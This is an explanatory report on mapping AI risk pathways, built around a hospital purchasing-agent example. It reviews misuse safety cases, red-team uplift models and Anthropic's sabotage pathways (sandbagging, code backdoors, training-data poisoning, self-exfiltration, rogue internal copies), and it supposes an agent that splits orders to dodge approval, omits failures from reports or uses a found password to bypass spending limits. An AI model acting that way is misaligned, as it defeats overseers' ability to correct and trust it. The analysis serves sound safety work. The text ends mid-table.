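Goemans and colleagues show how a developer could argue that an AI system lacks the ability to increase cyber risk unacceptably. They break that risk into "risk models", each combining an actor, a method of attack and a target. In their main example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of security uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

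Nobody can test this directly, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that should predict real ability. Goemans and colleagues use security puzzles that require finding a hidden string of text. The developer needs to know how well people at each skill level do on the puzzles without the system. It then tests the system in several ways, for example as an automated agent or with a person helping it. If the results show that the system can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer treats that risk model as acceptable.

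At each stage the argument moves from something broad to a list of narrower things, and each move needs a claim that the list is adequate:

| From | To | Claim about the list | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks | Domains such as cyber and biological weapons | It includes every major domain, and the total risk is acceptable | Outside assessments or a hazard analysis |
| Cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks | Together they cover every attack | None, because it is true by definition |
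| Conventional attacks | Risk models | The selection is justified | Risk modelling by outside authorities, or outside review |
| A proxy task | Ways of testing the system | They address the risk model adequately | Expert opinion |

The division into conventional and novel attacks is exhaustive only because "novel" covers every attack that isn't conventional. For novel attacks, which they don't claim to list, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after deployment, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for taking the system offline. They also name two defeaters: harm could happen before anyone notices it, and a developer has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

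The choice of risk models is harder to defend. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" ones, since a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones. Developers can then rely partly on the system's inability instead of a complete list, but they still have to know which attacks are easiest for an AI system. Some methods of attack are also state secrets. Goemans and colleagues leave open whether a developer has found all the relevant risk models, and they call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for safety cases of frontier AI.

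The choice of domain matters even more for the hospitals, because a model that fails every security puzzle could still obey the employee who prefers a particular glove company.

### A safety case that measures effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that without safeguards an AI assistant could give a novice meaningful help in causing large-scale harm. Its hypothetical developer has to show that the safeguards make this help take too much work to get.

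Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, whose members the developer pays to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain the information those requests ask for, and the developer records how long each success takes. The members may word their questions as they like and use any resource that a novice could. A separate team estimates how much time an attacker would lose to account bans. The developer then puts these times into an uplift model, which for any one situation calculates the expected damage per year:

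R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards reduce p(t) by slowing attackers down. If they add e weeks to an attack, the attacker has the same chance of success after t + e weeks as someone using an unguarded assistant has after t weeks.

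Suppose that ten people a year try to defraud the hospitals and that each success costs £100,000. Half of them give up after 4 weeks and half after 12. Without AI, their chances of success are 1% and 3%, so the expected loss is 10 × £100,000 × 2% = £20,000 a year. With an unguarded assistant, the chances are 4% and 12%, and the expected loss is £80,000. Now add safeguards that delay each fraudster by 8 weeks. Those who give up after 12 weeks get only as far as they would have in 4 weeks with the unguarded assistant, so their chance falls to 4%. Those who give up after 4 weeks do no better than they would without AI, so their chance falls to 1%. The expected loss is now £25,000, and the uplift has fallen from £60,000 to £5,000.

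Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. That assumption would fit the purchasing agent badly, because the agent can also make a false notice more credible.

The safety case makes a bigger assumption, that its map is complete. It claims that, within the class of harms under study, the assistant can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one pathway, which Clymer and colleagues call Y. The evidence is an expert assessment of capability test results. The red team works only on Y, so in the hospitals' example it would not reveal a second kind of fraud that added £50,000. After deployment the red team keeps searching and the developer promises to respond within a month, but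 this protects mainly against new ways around the safeguards, and much less against a pathway other than Y.

Like the list of misuses, the set of harmful requests is hard to make complete, though the problem is smaller in scale. Clymer and colleagues accept that covering every route to harm may be impractical, and they allow a "covering subset" with requests from each stage of the pathway. Where there are very many routes, they suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless uses. If people can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. A developer would need evidence for this inference, or at least expert judgement.

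The case also depends on assumptions about who the actors are. Clymer and colleagues dismiss data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) because nobody able to do it would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. That may well be right for pathogens, but it would be a poor assumption for the hospitals, since an engineer at the vendor who profits from a distributor's sales has an obvious motive.

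### Putting numbers on a set of scenarios

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to cover a whole field of misuse instead of one pathway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) presents SaferAI's method, which is designed to map every possible risk scenario for a model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and arrive at nine scenarios.

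They arrived at nine scenarios by combining actors, targets and methods of attack. For actors, they used a published five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. For targets, they sorted the critical sectors on official American and British lists into four groups. For methods, they started from records of real incidents and consulted experts. They then kept scenarios that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, and dropped any in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

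Pairing five levels of actor with four groups of targets gives 20 combinations, and the nine scenarios cover five of them. Six scenarios concern financially attractive targets, a group that includes hospitals. Two concern critical infrastructure, one concerns espionage, and none concerns the group that contains transport and emergency services. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they can't model everything in detail. Nine scenarios may be a reasonable sample, but they are far from an exhaustive map.

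For each scenario, the expected annual loss is the product of the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the probability of success, Murray and colleagues break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives. They then multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the previous one succeeding. They rejected attack trees because a tree for one typical network would not represent the variety of real ones, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts would have to supply too many estimates. Their model is closer to a single AND gate, in which every step must succeed, with alternatives only inside some of the steps. This keeps the calculation manageable, but a different route to the same harm needs its own scenario.

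The estimates first cover a world without useful AI, then attackers with AI of various abilities, as measured by two sets of test problems. Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part each had to supply about 50 estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model that played five imaginary experts, and one human expert reviewed its figures. A simulation then drew values at random from the estimates to find the spread of possible losses.

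In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. In the other two it was lower, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how the language model handled uncertainty. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree.

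*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a more recent level of ability, that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and compares the result with a legal benchmark of $1 billion. For each attack pathway it estimates the additional harm as:

q × N₀ × P × H

N₀ is the number of attacks before AI, q is the extra volume AI makes possible as a fraction of N₀, P is the probability that an extra attack succeeds, and H is the harm from each success. The field is still young. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 workshop report, describes only a small number of publications as the field's foundation.

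Developers' own lists can be even shorter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) deliberately focuses on a few catastrophic risks. Its two misuse threat models both concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers people with limited resources, and the other covers moderately resourced groups that create novel weapons. A hospital group would find nothing in the report about fraud.

### Harm assembled from harmless requests

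All these methods become less reliable when no single request or system looks dangerous. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers an attacker who has a weak model that will answer anything and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker can still achieve more by also asking the strong model questions that look innocent.

Suppose a fraud needs ordinary facts about hospitals' suppliers (A) and a convincing business letter (B). If one vendor's system provides A and another's provides B, neither vendor's map contains the whole minimal set {A, B}, and each vendor can truthfully report that its own system is not sufficient for the fraud. The same thing can happen inside one company if someone gets A and B through different accounts and the company's monitoring judges each account separately.

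Clymer and colleagues deal with part of this problem. Their red team is allowed to break a request into pieces and use other AI models, and the developer grades the information the team obtains, regardless of how the questions looked. A purchaser such as the hospital group can't run this test on every model a fraudster might use, but it has an advantage over the vendors because it controls the last steps. It can phone the supplier before changing any bank details, which works equally well however many models the fraudster used, if any.

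### New actors and neglected targets

Ranking attackers by skill can lead analysts to remove pairs of attackers and targets that look absurd. Murray and colleagues leave out hobbyists who attack critical infrastructure because hobbyists generally can't do so. AI might change that, but they can't find out whether it does if they exclude the pair from the start. They do test a milder version of the idea by pairing the same kind of attacker with small and large targets. They found no clear sign that AI leads ransomware attackers to larger companies, and the results for infrastructure were mixed.

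*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also warns that the volume of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do instead of on how many attackers there are. In its formula, N₀ is zero for an attack nobody has attempted before, so the estimated harm is zero however capable the AI becomes. Choosing scenarios by how common they have been also ignores untried attacks. Most of the 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored near zero for committing to search for previously unknown risks.

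Some targets are safe only because attacking them costs more than an attacker could expect to gain. Schneier suggests ignoring attacks that cost more than the contents of the safe, which is sensible as long as the costs don't change. Suppose a fraudster needs £2,000 worth of time to impersonate one of the hospitals' small suppliers, with a 5% chance of gaining £8,000. The expected gain is £400, so the attempt isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to £200, it becomes profitable. One attempt for each of the 300 small suppliers would give the hospitals an expected loss of £120,000, which is above the threshold for their map.

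Analysts can look for such cases by repeating the procedure with every cost divided by ten. The hospitals would then have to consider suppliers whose invoices are so small that the finance office has never thought to check them. The AI company Magic used the same factor when it set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

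## Listing the ways a system could cause harm by its own actions

The procedure for misuse starts from what a person might want. That doesn't work when the harm comes from the purchasing agent itself, because nobody knows what the agent would be aiming at, or whether it would have an aim. The infusion-set failure, for example, didn't require one. If analysts guess at an aim, such as avoiding being switched off, they will find the pathways that serve it and miss the rest.

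The hospitals know what the agent can do (its affordances) and what they must not lose. They can therefore start from its affordances and the valuable things within its reach, and ask what harmful actions each affordance permits. They then ask what might cause each action, which could be a goal the model learned in training, a badly set target, or an error.

### Starting from affordances

The purchasing agent has six affordances: it can read emails, search the web, query the stock database, keep notes, place orders and report to staff. The analysts then list the assets it could damage, including the supplies patients need, the hospitals' money, confidential prices and the records staff rely on. Analysts can easily forget a fifth asset, the overseers' ability to notice a problem and step in.

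Six affordances and five assets make 30 pairs, and checking each pair for three kinds of cause gives 90 questions. Most take a few seconds to answer. The table shows some that need more time.

| Affordance and asset | Harmful action | Learned goal | Badly set target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders; supplies for patients | The agent orders a substitute that doesn't fit | Training rewarded it for never leaving a request open | A manager demands savings of 10% | It takes "late" to mean "discontinued" |
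| Orders; money | It spends £60,000 in four orders of £15,000, so nobody has to approve them | It learned that asking for approval earns lower marks | A manager wants every request filled by Friday | It forgets its earlier orders and buys the same stock four times |
| Web search; confidential prices | It types a supplier's confidential price into a search engine | It learned that exact prices find better offers | The office asks it to beat every current price | It doesn't recognise the price as confidential |
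| Notes; records that staff rely on | It writes a misleading note | It learned to leave out facts that lead to extra checks | The office asks for notes of ten words or fewer | It copies the wrong date |
| Reports; the overseers' ability to step in | It leaves a failed order out of a report | Reviewers in training preferred reports without problems | The overseers ask to see only "important" problems | It mistakes the failed order for a completed one |

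Each of these rows is only part of a pathway. The infusion-set failure involved emails, notes and orders, so it would be spread over several pairs. The analysts can find such chains by taking each harmful action and asking which other affordance will use its result. A misleading note can affect every later order, so it deserves more attention than its row alone would justify.

The action comes before the cause in this procedure because a safeguard on the action can work whatever the cause. Software that adds up a month's spending on each item would flag the four £15,000 orders in all three cases, whereas a more relaxed deadline would help in only one.

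The cause of a harmful action still affects the chance that someone notices it. Suppose the overseers open one order in ten at random, and the agent places five harmful orders by mistake. The chance that they open at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 20 harmful orders, it rises to 88%. But an agent that had learned to avoid checks, and could tell which orders the overseers would open, might place all 20 without anyone seeing them.

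There is some evidence that models can behave like this. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. These simulations don't show how often a purchasing agent would do such things in ordinary work.

A list of affordances can also be too short, because an agent may be able to do things that nobody meant to allow. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. Suppose a supplier's email contains a password for its online shop. If the purchasing agent's web tool can fill in forms, the agent may be able to order from the shop directly, where the £20,000 limit doesn't apply. The analysts should therefore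 try out the tools instead of copying the list of affordances from the vendor's contract.

### The nine pathways in Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic (2025) reasoned similarly, on a much larger scale, in a pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4. The report covers "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It leaves out threats in which people who intend harm play a central role. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who wrote the report, describe it as practice for obligations that may apply to more capable models. Bowman writes in *Lessons from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

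The pilot report has nine pathways:

1. **Diffuse sandbagging on safety research.** The model deliberately does worse than it could on many research tasks, for example by writing buggy code or pursuing unpromising ideas.
2. **Targeted sabotage of safety research.** It tampers with a few important experiments so that they give the wrong answer.
3. **Backdoors in code.** It plants weaknesses in the company's software that later models could find easily and staff could not.
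4. **Poisoned training data.** It alters the data that the company uses to train later models, so that they pursue a goal of its choice.
5. **Leaks.** It puts the company's confidential information on the open internet.
6. **Self-exfiltration.** It copies its weights to an outside server and keeps itself running there.
7. **Rogue internal deployment.** It starts a copy of itself on the company's own computers, with fewer safeguards, and keeps the copy running.
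8. **Research sabotage at other AI developers.** It does at another company what pathways 1 to 4 describe at Anthropic.
9. **Decision sabotage in major governments.** It shapes the information that reaches officials in order to influence important decisions.

Anthropic looked for the settings where the model would have the most power. Seven of the nine pathways take place inside the company, because Anthropic expects to give its models many of their most powerful affordances there first. Computing power is also easier to obtain inside the company, and sabotage could most affect later AI systems. Anthropic adds that self-preservation, which helps with almost any goal, is most likely to become an issue there. It believes governments account for most of the remaining risk.

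This is a sensible way to look for catastrophes, but it leaves out most customers. A hospital group that used Claude as its purchasing agent would not fall under any of the nine pathways. Anthropic acknowledges that customers can connect its models to whatever they like and don't always tell the company what the consequences could be. It says this difficulty was not a major reason for giving such uses less attention.

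For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest of its actions would be. It then weighs four sources of reassurance:

- the limits of the model's capabilities, part of a general argument that rests on three claims about Opus 4
- evidence about the model's goals and tendencies
- the company's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour
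- anything specific to the pathway, such as limits on how a government uses the model

Anthropic grades the factors that make a pathway less likely as strong, moderate or weak. Diffuse sandbagging could consist of simple acts, but the model would have to perform them very often. For this pathway, Anthropic regards the lack of any sign of a consistent harmful goal as strong reassurance and monitoring as weak reassurance. Self-exfiltration would require fewer actions but much more skill. Anthropic regards monitoring as strong reassurance in that case, because it would probably catch a model that often makes mistakes.

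Either kind of reasoning does little to rule out a pathway that needs only one simple action, because the action takes little skill and need not reflect a consistent goal. Leaks are the only pathway that Anthropic rates low for both frequency and complexity. It considers them the least well controlled of the nine pathways and the most likely to lead to a significant incident. In a small test, Opus 4 leaked nothing in 11 scenarios run ten times each, but Anthropic says that its methods are far from ruling out rare cases. The infusion-set failure is similar, since it starts with one misread email.

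The grades are judgements, and Anthropic could not reach a consensus on a precise probability of catastrophe. Readers therefore can't add the grades up or work out how many moderate factors equal a strong one, but they can still use them to find the factor that a pathway's low rating depends on most.

Anthropic says under the heading "Other Pathways" that many more routes to catastrophe exist and that nobody understands them deeply. It claims that its evidence would also support an argument that any other severe sabotage pathway is largely under control. It calls this a narrower claim, and it doesn't argue that its list is sufficient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and its list.

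### Why the pathways stop before the catastrophe

The nine pathways end in intermediate outcomes, such as a backdoor in Anthropic's code, rather than in mass casualties. Each outcome could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of the risk to involve one of these outcomes or a similar one that the same safeguards would address.

With this approach, analysts don't have to predict the catastrophe. A backdoor could help a future model do many different things, and removing it would prevent all of them. Similarly, in the purchasing agent example, someone who corrects a false note doesn't need to know whether it would have led to a shortage of infusion sets or saline.

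The reasoning is easier to check as a formula. If C is the final harm and I₁ to Iₙ are the intermediate outcomes, then:

P(C) ≤ P(I₁) × P(C | I₁) + … + P(Iₙ) × P(C | Iₙ) + P(C without any of them)

Suppose the hospitals' only intermediate outcome is a seriously false note, which has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and one in 50 such notes leads to an injury. The yearly probability of an injury following a false note is then 2 in 10,000. But the agent could also misread a catalogue and immediately order the wrong item without writing a note. If the probability of injury by such routes is 9 in 10,000, the upper bound on the total is 11 in 10,000, which is above the hospitals' limit of 1 in 1,000, and checking the notes would not reveal this.

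A map of intermediate outcomes also needs a threshold for how much each one matters. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood were 2%, for example, the sabotage would have to raise it to at least 3%. Nobody can measure such a change directly, so analysts must judge whether an outcome meets the threshold.

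An intermediate outcome may also count as harmful only because of an assumption about what follows. For example, Anthropic assumes that its work reduces the risk of catastrophe on balance, so a leak that weakens the company increases that risk. Someone who doubts this assumption might still consider a leak serious, but would need another reason to list it as a pathway to catastrophe.

### How Anthropic changed its list

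Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, lists eight pathways and no longer includes leaks. A possible reason is that Anthropic had already judged in the pilot that a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways. Dropping leaks makes sense if catastrophe is the only concern, but only months earlier Anthropic had considered them the pathway most likely to cause a significant incident.

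At the same time, the threat model was broadened to cover "innocent mistakes" in especially important situations as well as harm from a model that pursues dangerous goals. However, none of the eight pathways is about mistakes. Diffuse sandbagging, for example, still requires the model to perform badly on purpose.

Anthropic also added detail to the remaining pathways. A model that planted a backdoor might give engineers an innocent explanation for the suspicious code. A model that copied itself to an outside server might make it easier for criminals to steal its weights, even if it failed to keep itself running. An adversary might plant a hidden behaviour in a model that a government uses. In the last two cases, a person's intentions matter as well as the model's, although the report mainly covers harm by models.

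The shorter list does not show that Anthropic thought its models had become safer, because some of the reassurance became weaker. For diffuse sandbagging, Anthropic graded its limited dependence on AI as a moderate factor in the pilot, since sandbagging would probably at most triple the time an experiment takes. In the Opus 4.6 report, it graded this factor as weak and raised the figure to four times. The grade for monitoring against self-exfiltration also fell from strong to moderate.

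Anthropic's February 2026 report keeps the same eight pathways for sabotage. It treats the effects of automated research separately, including the possibility that rapid progress disrupts the balance of power between nations. Anthropic thinks this disruption could happen even if people stay in control of the AI systems, so a list of a model's misaligned actions would not include it.

The April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview lists six pathways to harm. Anthropic left out pathways involving other AI developers and governments because it had released the model only to a small group of customers. This reason is plausible for governments, since Anthropic believes a model would need to influence many government decisions to do serious harm. But a limited release shows only that there are few customers, so for a full argument Anthropic would also need to say who they are and what access they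 give the model.

Anthropic changed the scope again in the update. It replaced "sabotage" with "undermining" in the name of the pathway for targeted attacks on research, and it excluded "honest mistakes". Harmful side effects of misaligned actions now counted even if the model did not intend to increase the risk, for instance if it started an unauthorised copy of itself to get around a limit on how fast it could work. This scope would include the purchasing agent's false stock counts but not the misread email about infusion sets.

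The update also excludes a way problems can spread without a misaligned action. When a company trains a new model on an older model's ordinary output, the new model can pick up the older one's tendencies. Anthropic treats this as a cause of misalignment in the new model and reserves the poisoned-data pathway for deliberate tampering. The distinction is reasonable, but analysts who look only at the list of pathways could forget to check for accidental transfer.

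In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic graded no factor as strong for any of the six pathways. It judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, even though it considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. The model was more capable, and Anthropic could no longer rule out any pathway based only on limits to what it allowed the model to do.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, "Model 2". It returns to eight pathways by restoring the two about other AI developers and governments. Anthropic had left those two out in April because of one earlier model's limited release, a reason that need not apply to other models.

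The August report also considers harm through unlisted pathways separately from harm through the eight, and treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a further source of risk. Cases such as the vendor's engineer who trains the purchasing agent to favour a distributor now fit more clearly. Anthropic raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Although the estimate changed, the eight pathways are essentially the same as in February.

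### DeepMind's threat models and the outside reviewers' pathways

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro uses three threat models for an AI that covertly pursues its own aims, divided by the kind of work the AI does. In code sabotage, it tampers with software. In research sabotage, it interferes with research. In decision sabotage, it misleads people who rely on its advice. A bank or a hospital could use these threat models too, since both have staff who write code and managers who take advice.

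The researchers who reviewed that safety case in 2026 instead divided pathways by their place in the chain leading to harm. The first class is the precursor pathways described earlier, which prepare the way for a later model, and the second is pathways that produce the harm themselves. Most of Anthropic's pathways resemble precursors because they end in conditions that would help bring about a later catastrophe. A faulty software update that shuts down hospitals would belong in the second class.

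The table compares the lists. For the reviewers, it shows the class each action would most naturally fit, whether or not they discuss that action.

| Harmful action | Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and February 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 | DeepMind | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging safety research, diffusely or in a few places | Two pathways | Two pathways | Two pathways | Two pathways | Research sabotage | Precursor |
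| Planting backdoors in code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Code sabotage | Precursor |
| Poisoning training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps research sabotage | Precursor |
| Leaking confidential information | Yes | No | No | No | Not named | Produces the harm, if the loss is large enough |
| Copying itself to an outside server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | Precursor |
| Running an unauthorised copy inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | Precursor |
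| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Research sabotage | Precursor |
| Misleading governments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Decision sabotage | Either |
| Causing a critical system to fail through an ordinary error | No | In scope, but no pathway | Excluded | No pathway | Not named | Produces the harm |
| Performing so well that staff stop checking | No | No | No | No | Not named | Precursor |

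Anthropic's lists are the most specific about how a model could escape control or influence its successors. An engineer who reads "copies its weights to an outside server" can ask how much data would be transferred and who would notice. "Code sabotage" has to be made more specific before an engineer can ask such questions, but it applies to more organisations. The reviewers' two classes are broader still. They mainly add harm that doesn't depend on a later model, and harm that starts with ordinary unreliability or with staff who trust a model too much.

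In its pilot report, Anthropic says that Opus 4 sometimes makes mistakes in arithmetic with two or three digits, and has tried to receive payments at account numbers it made up. Anthropic treats such errors as partly reassuring, because a model that makes them is unlikely to carry out a complicated plan unnoticed. But if the hospital's purchasing agent made similar errors, they could be the harm itself. It might order 90 boxes of a drug instead of 900, or send a supplier's payment to an account that doesn't exist.

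Ordinary mistakes can arguably be left off a list of sabotage pathways. The people at Anthropic who review the work and validate important results can catch innocent errors as well as deliberate ones. Innocent errors are also not deliberately hidden where people are least likely to look. But this argument depends on the people and the checks, so it may not hold in another organisation. The hospitals' overseers, for example, missed the ill-fitting infusion sets.

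### Using a published list for another deployment

Once the hospitals have gone through the agent's affordances, they can use these lists to look for gaps in their own. For each published pathway, they can ask what would correspond to it in purchasing. If they started with Anthropic's list, they might spend their time on self-exfiltration and never ask about infusion sets.

Some pathways are closed as long as the deployment stays the same. The agent can't copy its own weights because the vendor holds them and the agent has no access to them. It can't start an unauthorised copy of itself because it has no tool for running code. The analysts should record both reasons on the map, because they would need to reassess these pathways if the vendor added such a tool.

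Others have an equivalent that is easy to overlook. A leak could occur if the agent includes confidential prices in its searches. Decision sabotage could occur in the agent's quarterly report comparing suppliers, which managers use to decide whom to keep. For poisoned training data, the analysts should ask the vendor whether it trains new versions of the agent on the hospitals' orders and notes. If it does, an unsuitable substitution that nobody corrected this year could train next year's version to make the same one.

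For the purchasing agent, the equivalent of sabotaging safety research is weakening the checks on itself. Suppose the hospitals ask it to summarise its own errors each month so that the two overseers can decide which orders to examine. A biased summary would direct them to the wrong orders, whether the agent had learned to hide its mistakes or had failed to recognise them. The overseers could check the summary against a random sample of orders that they draw themselves.

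## Checking a deployment part by part with fixed questions

Answering the hospitals' 90 questions about affordances and assets still requires analysts to imagine the specific ways harm could occur. An analyst who asks how the purchasing agent's orders could harm patients' supplies may think of a wrong order but not a missing one. Engineers in several industries reduce this risk by asking the same short list of questions about every part of a system, including parts where nobody expects trouble. They record the answers in a grid, with a row for each part and a column for each question.

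Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, write that any hazard analysis method consists of a way to describe the system, a theory of how problems arise and a procedure for searching. The four methods in the table differ in all three.

| Method | Origin | What analysts go through | Questions about each | What it was built to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | US military, 1940s | Parts | How could it fail, and what would follow? | Single failures that disable a larger system |
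| HAZOP | The chemical company ICI, 1960s | Flows | Guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" | Departures from the design of a chemical plant |
| STRIDE | Microsoft, 1999 | Data flows | Six kinds of threat | Attacks on software |
| STPA | MIT, 2000s | Control actions | Four ways of being unsafe | Accidents in which every part may work as designed |

### FMEA, HAZOP and STRIDE

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as a bottom-up method, because analysts start from the known ways a part fails and work out the effect on the whole system. Designers use the results to make sure no single failure can create a hazard, often by adding a backup. Attack trees work in the opposite direction, from the harm down to its causes.

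For the purchasing agent, the parts would include the language model, the notes, the stock database and the ordering tool. Many analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. A false note might get 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 and an outage of the ordering tool 4 × 5 × 1 = 20, so the notes would deserve attention first. But multiplying can mislead, because a deadly failure that is rare and obvious (10 × 2 × 2) gets the same 40 as a nuisance (2 × 4 × 5). In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a rating of how much each failure needs further action.

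FMEA analysts usually assume that one thing fails at a time and everything else works normally, so they could list the misread email as a failure and still miss the shortage of infusion sets. They would expect some ill-fitting sets to arrive and the agent to reorder when the old ones ran low. But the stock database normally counts both kinds together, so the agent doesn't reorder.

HAZOP, short for "hazard and operability study", grew out of work at ICI in 1963, when three people spent three days a week for four months examining the design of a phenol plant. Analysts divide a plant into sections and combine guide words with properties such as flow and pressure to get possible deviations, such as "no flow" or "more pressure". For each deviation, they look for causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

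The guide words also work for information. Suppose a supplier emails that infusion sets will arrive three weeks late. The table shows what the agent might write in its notes instead.

| Guide word | What the agent records |
|---|---|
| No | Nothing, because it never opens the email |
| More | A delay of three months |
| Less | A delay of three days |
| As well as | The delay, plus an instruction that someone hid in the email |
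| Part of | The delay, but not which item is late |
| Reverse | An early delivery |
| Other than | That the supplier has stopped making the sets |

"As well as" leads to the hijacked agent, and "other than" leads to the infusion-set pathway. But someone still has to think of the particular false note, because "other than" covers every message except the right one.

STRIDE stands for six threats: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). Analysts diagram how data moves and consider the threats for each flow and for its sender and receiver. With the supplier's email, an outsider could pose as the supplier, or someone could alter the message on its way. The supplier could later deny having quoted a price, and a competitor could read that price.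 A flood of junk mail could bury a notice of delay. Hidden text could exploit the agent's authority to place orders.

All of these threats involve an attacker, so someone using STRIDE would probably miss the honest email that the agent misreads. The glove fraud would also be easy to miss, because the employee uses their own account and powers the hospitals gave them.

### Setting up STPA for the purchasing agent

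Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars once halted a ferry system in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, so nobody could drive the cars ashore. Every car and every ferry had worked as designed. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind STPA to explain accidents like this one as well as those caused by ordinary failures.

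STPA analysts go through control actions, which are the commands and decisions by which one part of a system directs another. They begin, however, with the losses they want to prevent. The hospitals' map covers serious injury to a patient (L1) and a loss above £100,000 (L2). The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to those losses:

- H1: A hospital has fewer usable supplies than its patients need (L1).
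- H2: A ward has unsafe supplies ready for use (L1).
- H3: The group has committed money to supplies that it doesn't need or that cost well above the market price (L2).

"The agent misreads an email" doesn't belong on this list, because it is a possible cause of a hazard, not a state of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to group their hazards if they have more than about seven to ten, because gaps are hard to see in a long list. Analysts can also reverse each hazard to get a safety requirement. For example, H1 becomes "Every hospital must have enough usable supplies for its patients."

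Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what each controller finds out afterwards. The table shows the hospitals' control structure.

| Controller | Control action | What it directs | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set a target | The agent | Monthly figures |
| Purchasing staff | Set a preferred supplier | The agent | The agent's reports |
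| Overseers | Approve an order above £20,000 | The ordering tool | Cost and delivery date |
| Overseers | Cancel an order | The supplier | Cost and delivery date |
| Overseers | Suspend the agent | The agent | The agent's reports |
| Vendor | Update the model | The agent | Test results and complaints |
| Agent | Write a note | Its own later tasks | None |
| Agent | Place an order | The supplier | Suppliers' emails and stock counts |

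The table shows only that each controller can give a command, not that anyone obeys it or that the feedback is accurate.

Drawing the structure can expose a problem before anyone fills in the grid. Falzone and Treynor Sloss cite four conditions for controlling a process: a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how it works and a way to observe its state. The hospitals' overseers can cancel an order, but they get no information about whether the item fits, so the fourth condition isn't met. Such gaps seem to be common in software. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that Google frequently finds missing or inadequate feedback when it introduces teams to STPA, because developers put more thought into commands than into feedback.

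### A full row of the grid

The analysts now ask how each control action could lead to a hazard if the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. Duration matters only for actions that continue. A single order has no duration, but suppose the hospitals' tool also accepts standing orders, which repeat until someone stops them. The row for "place an order" could then look like this:

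| Question | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
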